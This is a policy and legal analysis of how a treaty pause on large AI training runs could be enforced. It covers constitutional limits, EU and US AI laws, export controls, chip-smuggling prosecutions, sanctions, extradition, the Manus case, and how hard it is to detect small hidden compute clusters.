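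The best reply is to aim the ban at conduct and leave most publication alone. A government can restrict experiments on large numbers of chips, as it does experiments on dangerous pathogens, and it can refuse to fund forbidden work. It can also restrict some expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, but noted that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. A similar law could forbid engineers to advise an illegal project while still letting them write about AI. The government would then need to suppress only a few results, such as instructions for training a forbidden model on unmonitored chips, and would have to justify each order promptly to a judge.

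This would restrain company laboratories, which need chips and staff, much more than a theorist working on paper. Open theoretical work could still make training more efficient, so governments would have to lower the compute limits over time. That drawback is probably worth accepting in the United States, because a court could strike down a broader publication ban altogether.

Taking chips raises a separate constitutional problem because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to farmers' raisins. A government that took 100,000 H100s from law-abiding owners would owe about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price in the MIRI draft. It would probably owe nothing for banning certain uses of them. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a state's alcohol ban made a brewery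 almost worthless, and the Court required no compensation. The MIRI draft mostly follows this cheaper route by letting owners keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely after moving them to a monitored site. The government would not have to pay for chips it confiscates as punishment for a crime, but the penalty could not be grossly disproportionate to the offense.

### What current laws can stop

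None of the main laws on advanced AI in the EU or the American states can enforce a pause on training. Their thresholds are also too high. The pause's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, but the EU's closest rules start at 10²⁵ FLOP and those of California and New York at 10²⁶.

| Law | What it covers | Can it stop a training run? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | No, but it can keep a model off the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
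| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No, disclosure and incident reports only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No, disclosure and incident reports only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois laws on AI therapy (2025) and hiring (2026) | Particular uses of AI | No | $10,000 per violation under the therapy law |

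The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, including a foreign company's model sold in the EU. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore finish a training run that the pause forbids and keep the model for its own researchers, and the Commission would have no product to recall.

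California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that had promised in its framework to stop training at a certain danger level would break the law by continuing. But the company writes the framework, and the state can only seek a fine. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and a pause statute could build on that protection.

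### What would deter a company

Two press reports from September 2026 help show what the EU's 3 percent would mean for OpenAI. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion, which projects current sales over a full year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the company hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). If both reports are right, 3 percent of the run rate is about $2.1 billion, or 0.15 percent of the valuation. The legal maximum would probably be lower, since the EU uses the previous year's turnover and OpenAI has been growing quickly. California's $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue at the reported run rate.

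Suppose that an illegal model would add 10 percent to such a company's value, or $140 billion. If the only penalty were the $2.1 billion fine, the company would come out far ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Now suppose that the authorities also destroy the model whenever they catch the company, before it earns anything. With *p* as the chance of detection, breaking the law is a bad bet only if

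2.1*p* > 140(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 98.5 percent. If the company also loses its license, and with it half its existing value, the loss on the left rises from $2.1 billion to $702.1 billion and the required chance falls to about 17 percent. The 10 and 50 percent are guesses. Still, license loss would remain a much stronger deterrent than the fine across a wide range of assumptions, provided the company believed that the government would go through with it. A government might hesitate to ruin a company on which hospitals, banks and its own army depend.

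Seizing 100,000 H100s would cost their owner about $3.1 billion, more than the EU fine, and would make a second attempt much harder. If a cloud company owned the chips, the threat of losing them would give it a strong reason to watch its customers.

Personal liability deters engineers and executives whom a corporate fine barely affects, because shareholders pay the fine but the individual would serve the prison sentence. American law sometimes holds executives responsible for violations that they had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. But the offense was minor and the fine was small, and courts would want proof that an executive knew of the violation before imposing a long prison term.

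Punishment is unlikely to deter an executive who believes that a rival is about to build superintelligence first, and a trial would come too late if the model is as dangerous as supporters of a pause fear. The agency therefore needs the power to halt a training run immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. American mine inspectors have a similar power to order workers out of a mine when they find an imminent danger.

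### When a government protects its own company

A government that sees its leading AI company as a military or economic asset can pass a good statute and barely enforce it. It can leave inspectors' posts empty or decide not to prosecute. American courts would rarely intervene, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

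The US chemical weapons statute gives companies some protection from international inspections. The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The Arms Control Association reported that, after the 1999 rules, the Commerce Department also planned to host only one inspection team at a time and to refuse industry inspections within a week of each other, citing staff shortages and the need to protect trade secrets. A government could give the same reasons to shield an AI company from inspection.

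Europe's handling of the Volkswagen emissions fraud is a less technical example. American researchers and regulators exposed the company's cheating software in 2015, after German authorities had approved its cars for years. In December 2016 the European Commission began proceedings against Germany and several other EU members for failing to apply their own penalties to Volkswagen.

The MIRI draft could also allow favoritism. The Coalition Technical Body can authorize runs above the limit for activities it considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exemption for the other's favored company, but they could also agree to exempt both companies. Sensitive sites may get lighter inspections, so a company might move its work to a military base.

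National law can make it harder for a government to shelter its own company. A license could lapse automatically when a company refuses entry to inspectors, so that no official has to revoke it. Competitors and citizens could have the right to sue violators, as they do under the US Clean Air Act. A competitor that has stopped its own training would have the motive and the money to sue. Whistleblowers could report directly to the Coalition Technical Body, as the MIRI draft allows, in case the ministry that receives domestic complaints is protecting the company. A determined government could still repeal these rules or ignore its courts. Other parties to the treaty could then accuse it of a breach, but they could not revoke the company's license themselves.

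## Reaching companies and people in other countries

A state's police cannot shut down a data center in another country, even if the state's own law forbids the training there. The state has to wait for the engineers to come home, persuade the other government to hand them over, or cut off something the project needs from outside, such as chips, cloud services, customers or money. It may not have long to do this, because Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A company that moved abroad with its staff and its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would not need to catch up.

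### Writing a law that applies abroad

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank over shares they had bought in Australia. They argued that the fraud had begun at the bank's subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the securities fraud statute covered only shares listed on American exchanges and other shares bought in the United States.

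*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it does not, the court asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. The European Community had accused an American tobacco company of taking part in international money laundering. The Court held that the racketeering statute reached some crimes committed abroad, but that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries suffered in the United States. A pause statute that let competitors sue violators would therefore need a separate provision to allow suits over injuries suffered abroad.

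General language in a statute is not enough to reach conduct abroad. The trademark statute at issue in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) applied to all commerce that Congress may regulate, and an American maker of remote controls had used it to win about $96 million, mostly for sales abroad. The Supreme Court set the award aside because the statute covered only infringing use in the United States, even if use abroad had effects there. A pause statute that forbade training "affecting American commerce" could fail to reach training abroad for the same reason.

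Congress has written clearer laws, such as the chemical weapons statute, which expressly covers US nationals who commit the offense abroad. A pause statute should do the same for US companies, and should also state that a parent company must control its foreign subsidiaries. An engineer in California who operates chips in another country is an easier case, because her conduct takes place in California.

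### Extradition and evidence

To try someone who stays abroad, prosecutors need extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect by another country. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. Countries that join a pause would meet this condition by criminalizing the same acts, but a country that hasn't joined and where large training runs are legal would not.

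Prosecutors can sometimes charge a different crime when the other country doesn't outlaw the original conduct. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran, but a judge in British Columbia ruled in 2020 that the alleged deception would be fraud under Canadian law. An AI executive could face extradition on the same basis for lying to a bank about a forbidden training run, but not for the run itself.

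Meng went home in September 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors, who later dropped the charges. China had detained two Canadians within days of her arrest in Canada, and freed them as she left. Other governments will remember this when asked to make similar arrests.

The United States and China, the two governments that would lead the pause, have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. They therefore need another arrangement. One model is the 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking, which requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite him or to send the case to its own prosecutors.

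Evidence held abroad is also hard to get. Under mutual legal assistance, one government asks another to collect records or question witnesses. A White House review group found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities skip this process and demand data that an American cloud company controls, even if the servers are abroad. But China's Data Security Law forbids people and companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign police without official approval.

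### Cutting off chips

The United States can stop foreign companies, as well as its own, from supplying a project. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government broad power over exports. Under that act, the foreign direct product rule requires a license for some goods made entirely abroad. The rule applies if the goods are the direct product of certain American technology, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

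The Commerce Department applied this rule to Huawei in 2020, and the chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. But by 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The rule works best while nobody outside its reach can make the chips, and it gives the target a strong reason to learn how to make them.

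A second power restricts what "US persons" can do, including abroad. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under American law and anyone in the United States. Since October 2022 they have needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. Congress could apply a similar rule to forbidden AI training. A laboratory could avoid it by replacing its American staff, and a foreign subsidiary of an American company is not itself a US person.

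Current American export controls are aimed largely at China, which would be a leading party to the pause. The United States would have to redirect them at countries outside the agreement, and China would need equivalent rules for its own chipmakers. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make inspection easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate.

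### What smugglers have moved

Several American prosecutions show how many chips get past the controls. The largest concerns servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a California company that prosecutors have not charged. A Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

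At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s. The real number was probably lower, because the money paid for complete servers and some contained newer chips. Still, 16,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours.

The smugglers also fooled an inspector. They filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels onto them. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, then made false statements to the visiting Commerce Department officer, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun has pleaded guilty to four charges and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. When Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported Sun's plea, Super Micro's co-founder,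 Yih-Shyan Liaw, had pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive.

Two other cases are smaller but still far above the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored:

- Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, appeared in court on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported. He faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.
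- Alan Hao Hsu admitted using his Texas company to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors then announced the arrests of two more men in the same investigation, in which smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) noted that President Trump had meanwhile allowed Nvidia to sell some of its chips to China legally.

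Other governments have started their own cases. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is investigating whether server buyers made false declarations, and that its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation. The company disputes this. Singapore can pursue the case without enforcing American export law, because lying on Singaporean paperwork is an offense there. A pause would benefit if each transit country prosecuted such cases under its own law.

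Inspectors would also need better ways to check that a server is real. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose rough location can be verified by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world. An empty case could not respond, but a smuggler who extracted the secret key from a real chip could fake its location, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

### Cutting off rented computing

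A laboratory that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. American export controls generally apply to shipping a chip and mostly don't cover its later use over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, apparently within the law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

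A pause also requires cloud companies to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used the president's emergency economic powers to propose a rule that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. A customer could still hide its identity by using a shell company.

A provider that knows who its customers are can cut them off quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A provider with offices and customers in the host country must answer to the courts there. The pause can also be ignored by a local cloud company that does no business in any country party to it.

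### Closing the market

The EU can regulate a foreign AI company by setting conditions for selling to Europeans. Article 2 of its AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU.

This kind of power can change what companies do worldwide. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, although the US Justice Department had asked only for limited sales of assets. Chambers' *offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the meta manus transaction* recounts that the companies abandoned the whole deal because their agreement required EU approval.

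The AI Act gives the EU much less power over research. Besides the exemption for work before a model reaches the market, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(3) excludes military and national security uses. The preamble also suggests that using a model only for internal work may not count as putting it on the market.

A pause law could instead ban every product of a company that broke the limit anywhere. Similarly, the American law on TikTok required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control or lose the American market. TikTok had about 170 million users there, and in early 2026 ByteDance's share of the American business fell below 20 percent. A ban might not deter a government-funded laboratory, which may have no foreign customers to lose.

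### Cutting off money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Since most international banks need access to dollars, the threat reaches well beyond the United States. On 24 November 2026, nearly eight years after the criminal case became public, a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of charges including bank fraud and sanctions violations. The Justice Department said Huawei had misled banks about its business in Iran to obtain billions of dollars in credit and access to dollar clearing, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, and the company disputes the other verdicts.

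Secondary sanctions work faster. They threaten foreigners who do business with the target, so a bank in a third country must choose between the target and access to the American financial system. Most banks choose to keep their American access. But after the US Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012, the bank had little American business left to protect and kept handling payments for Iran.

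The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A laboratory could argue that the exemption protects papers and code, and perhaps model weights. Congress should settle the question in the pause statute.

American controls on outbound investment come close to what a pause would need from investors. They took effect in January 2025 and cover some Chinese AI companies (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). They bar certain investments in systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and require reports on others above 10²³. They also require American companies to take reasonable steps to stop foreign firms they control from making forbidden investments. A pause could use the same structure with a lower limit and a different list of countries.

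### How other governments resist

Even allies have refused to accept American rules that reach this far. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain ordered companies to honor their contracts, and a Dutch court told an American-owned subsidiary to deliver. The administration lifted the restrictions that November.

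The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets companies sue for losses those laws cause. A pause statute is not among those laws, but the EU could add it. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies even when no American official has ordered the company to comply. It also told national courts to weigh the losses a company would suffer if it kept doing business with the sanctioned customer. Many European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

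China has a broader set of countermeasures. Under rules issued in 2021, its Commerce Ministry can order companies not to obey foreign laws that it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year allows retaliation against people who help impose sanctions on China and lets Chinese companies harmed by sanctions sue those who carry them out. The government added detailed regulations in March 2025.

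Since 15 September 2026 Chinese officials have also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export controls or if their departure might harm the country's industrial or technological security. The same rules let officials refuse entry to some foreigners in response to sanctions, according to an August 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. If China joined the pause, it could use the exit rules to keep researchers from moving to a laboratory in a country that hadn't joined. If it stayed out, it could use its other counter-measures to protect companies that the pause was meant to stop.

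Governments that resist argue that a state is governing territory that isn't its own when it tells foreign companies what they may sell from their own countries. This objection is strong when the only connection to the United States is a dollar payment or an American machine in the factory, but much weaker when a state refuses to sell its own goods. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention, though it did violate a treaty between the two countries. Parties to a pause could agree not to use blocking laws against one another's enforcement measures, but the agreement would not bind non-parties.

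### A laboratory that leaves

Suppose an American laboratory moves its headquarters, most of its staff and its model weights to a country outside the agreement, incorporates a new company there and uses local chips. The United States would still have some control over most of what the laboratory needs.

| What the laboratory needs | What the United States can still do | How the laboratory might cope |
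|---|---|---|
| Chips left behind | Monitor them, or seize them after a conviction | Use chips already abroad |
| Model weights | Prosecute whoever exported them, if the law covered weights at the time | Keep using the copy |
| American staff | Charge them, and arrest them if they return or visit a country that will extradite them | Stay away, or hire locally |
| Foreign staff | Refuse visas, and seek extradition if the law covers them | Stay in the host country |
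| New chips and repairs | Require licenses, including for some foreign-made chips | Stockpile, smuggle or buy from non-parties |
| Rented computing | Order American cloud companies to cut it off | Use a local provider |
| Customers | Ban its products | Live on investors' or state money |
| Money | Freeze American assets and threaten foreign banks | Use local banks and currencies |

The weights are the hardest to recover. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up less than a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of weights from some models trained above 10²⁶ FLOP, but in May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. A pause statute would have to control weights before the company left, and require the company, as a condition of its license, to get approval for any move.

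Supply controls would matter more the longer the laboratory kept working. If it had 10,000 H100s abroad, it could cross the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, before most governments could draft a sanctions order. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips 116 days. In that time, governments could cut off cloud services and replacement parts, and some of the staff might decide to go home.

### What happened to Manus

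The Manus case shows how much a former home state can do about a company that has moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks. Its developers began work at a Beijing company founded in 2022. In mid-2025 they moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore, and by December the business had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that Meta was buying it. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

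China responded by pressuring the founders. Officials called two of them to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The restriction may have been informal, since Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance. Chambers also notes that China's Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

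On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no reasons for the decision, and OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the order did not name Meta. China's Foreign Investment Law covers "indirect" investment in China, and the order referred to the Manus "project" without naming the Singapore company. Chambers infers from this that officials treated the product, its technology and its team as one Chinese undertaking that had moved abroad. The decision cannot be appealed under the law.

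Meta's acquisition of Manus was later reversed. In August, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the travel restrictions on Manus's founders, while Tencent and earlier investors planned to buy the company back from Meta, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported that the company resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September.

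Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, concludes that relocating to Singapore will not protect a business that remains Chinese in substance. Relocating did not protect Manus's sale to Meta, but China did not stop Manus from developing AI in Singapore, and apparently did not try. China wanted to keep an American company from getting the technology, whereas a government enforcing a pause would want the work itself to stop.

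China also had advantages that another government might lack. The founders came when officials summoned them, companies linked to Manus were still registered in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A laboratory that moved to escape a pause would try to cut such ties first, and its executives would have good reason to refuse a summons home.

Even with those advantages, eight months passed between the announcement of the sale and Manus's return to independence. Manus told users that it would delete some of their data as part of the separation, but a government cannot take back the knowledge Meta's engineers gained in the meantime. If the asset had been a set of model weights, the buyer could have kept a copy.

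## Finding and stopping groups that act in secret

China knew who had founded Manus and could summon them to Beijing. A government facing a secret group first has to learn that the group exists, and by then the group may have finished training its AI model. Private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons pose a similar problem, and every state has had a legal duty to deal with them since 2004.

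### Resolution 1540 and its record

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds all states, including those outside the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States may not support non-state actors (those acting without lawful state authority) in any attempt to obtain or use these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, transport or use the weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of these acts. They must also account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders, and regulate exports along with the financing and transport behind them.

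A committee of all fifteen Council members, with a small group of experts, reviews what states report about their own laws, but the resolution created no inspectors. The Council asked for first reports within six months. More than 21 years after that deadline, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

Many reports describe incomplete laws. The BWC ISU (2022), the UN office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, noted that states worldwide had 61 percent of the possible measures on record for nuclear weapons, 58 percent for chemical weapons and 50 percent for biological weapons. These figures include measures whether or not anyone enforces them. In Southeast Asia, through which smugglers have routed AI servers, six of the eleven ASEAN states had export control laws by March 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026),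 a newsletter from the UN disarmament office.

In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, What's In Blue reported. Any member can block the experts' proposals, and the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the committee to keep the experts under strict direction. A similar committee for AI would probably have the same dispute over how tightly to control its experts.

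Nobody knows how many plots the resolution has prevented. It gave states without relevant laws a reason to pass them, and UN Press' *9973rd Meeting (AM)* records that 24 countries made 33 requests for help. But it depends on governments being able to enforce the law, and Islamic State made and used mustard gas in the mid-2010s in parts of Iraq and Syria where no government could.

### Khan and Aum Shinrikyo

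The Council adopted the resolution less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, confessed to selling nuclear technology. In the early 1970s Khan had worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He went home in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a nuclear weapon design.

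A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network spread its work across so many countries that few officials saw more than a small part of it. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts and later said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Other suppliers worked in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa, and a middleman in Dubai arranged shipments. The CIA eventually recruited a Swiss engineer inside the network. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted to Italy, which exposed the trade.

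Some governments had suspected Khan for decades. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. Pakistan's president pardoned him a day after his televised confession, and foreign investigators never got to question him. It is unclear whether he was a non-state actor, because he ran a state laboratory and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

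Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made chemical weapons without state support. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and spent an estimated $30 million on the weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least thirteen and injuring thousands. But the group achieved much less than it had planned. Its sarin factory never reached full production, the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and the anthrax it sprayed there in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

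Japanese police could have found the sarin sooner. Villagers near Aum's compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and by November police had found a chemical trace of sarin in soil nearby. But investigators had focused on a Matsumoto resident whose wife was among the victims, and Aum's status as a religious corporation made them cautious. Making sarin was not itself a crime in Japan until April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

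Aum attacked the subway partly to disrupt a police raid that it expected. An AI group that expected a raid could send its model weights abroad, so police would need to cut the site's connections before they entered. Copies of the weights could be hard to trace, as they were with Khan's designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2008 that much of his network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, and inspectors could not be sure who else had copies.

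### How large a hidden project must be

A forbidden training run could cost much less than Aum's chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 117 chip-days. At that rate, reaching the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11,700 chip-days. Renting an H100 commonly cost $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so the smaller run would cost about $7,000 and the larger one about $700,000. With $30 million, a group could buy about 960 H100s at the 2025 price and cross the prohibition threshold in 12 days.

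Whether anyone would notice a secret cluster depends mostly on how many chips are in one place. The table combines the estimates of detectability with the timetable for registering clusters that Scher and colleagues set out in an appendix.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Can authorities find it? | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide | Day 1 |
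| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | No plan to look | Never |

Satellites and power meters work well for the largest sites in the table but hardly at all for the smallest. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Even for larger sites, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

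From 1,000 chips down to 16, each target date falls at or just before the point when a run begun on the treaty's first day would cross the prohibition threshold. But a 900-chip cluster, which is in the group due by day 100, could cross the threshold on day 13. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline for consolidating every covered cluster. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is more believable, but it would leave many states in breach for most of that time.

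### How better methods erode the limit

All these times assume the training methods of 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, work that takes 16 chips today will take 0.6 of a chip in three years. A few gaming graphics cards could supply that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, but they doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

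The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covered models from 2012 to 2023. Its uncertainty range was wide, with the computation needed halving every 5 to 14 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, gives a much higher estimate. Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

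*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests, however, that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress. Using small-scale experiments and earlier research, it could explain less than a 100-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain appeared only at large scale, where a secret group is least able to work.

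| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | H100s needed in three years for the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 4.6 |
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | MIRI draft | 0.6 |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 0.1 |
| 16-fold | Scher, lower figure | 0.004 |
| 60-fold | Scher, higher figure | 0.00007 |

The last two rows are poor forecasts for a pause. Scher measured how quickly developers caught up with a capability that someone else had already reached, and those developers could learn from stronger models and published research. A pause would cut off much of both. The slower rates may also be too high for a small group working alone, since they reflect the work of thousands of researchers.

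Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. A similar discovery would let two or three chips do the work of sixteen, and regulators might not hear of it until someone had used it.

The hardware limit may also have to fall because training can be spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in such training to let many data centers act as one, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small ones. The MIRI draft's commentary already considers lowering the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Each cut would put more universities, small companies and hobbyists under surveillance, and searches are least effective at finding clusters this small.

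### Whether a secret group could reach the frontier

A hidden group would probably remain far behind the leading companies. By 2025, the largest developers had passed 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. A run of that size would take 100 hidden H100s about 32 years. A group with 1,000 would need more than three years and would have to keep a site of that size secret throughout. It would also need skilled people. Aum had money and scientists but repeatedly failed at work that experienced weapons laboratories had mastered.

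Few people have experience with frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six major models and an allowance for companies that publish no such list. They regard a few hundred people as critical, citing David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. These figures are rough, since a contributor list can include people with minor roles.

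A secret group, however, doesn't have to repeat all of the leading companies' work. It can download a model whose weights are already public. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take 16 H100s ten years. The same 16 chips could give the downloaded model another 10²³ FLOP of training, the draft's cap for older models, in 73 days. Nobody knows whether that much extra training could make an old model dangerous. The risk depends heavily on which models companies have released before the pause starts, so each year of delay gives a secret group a better model to start from.

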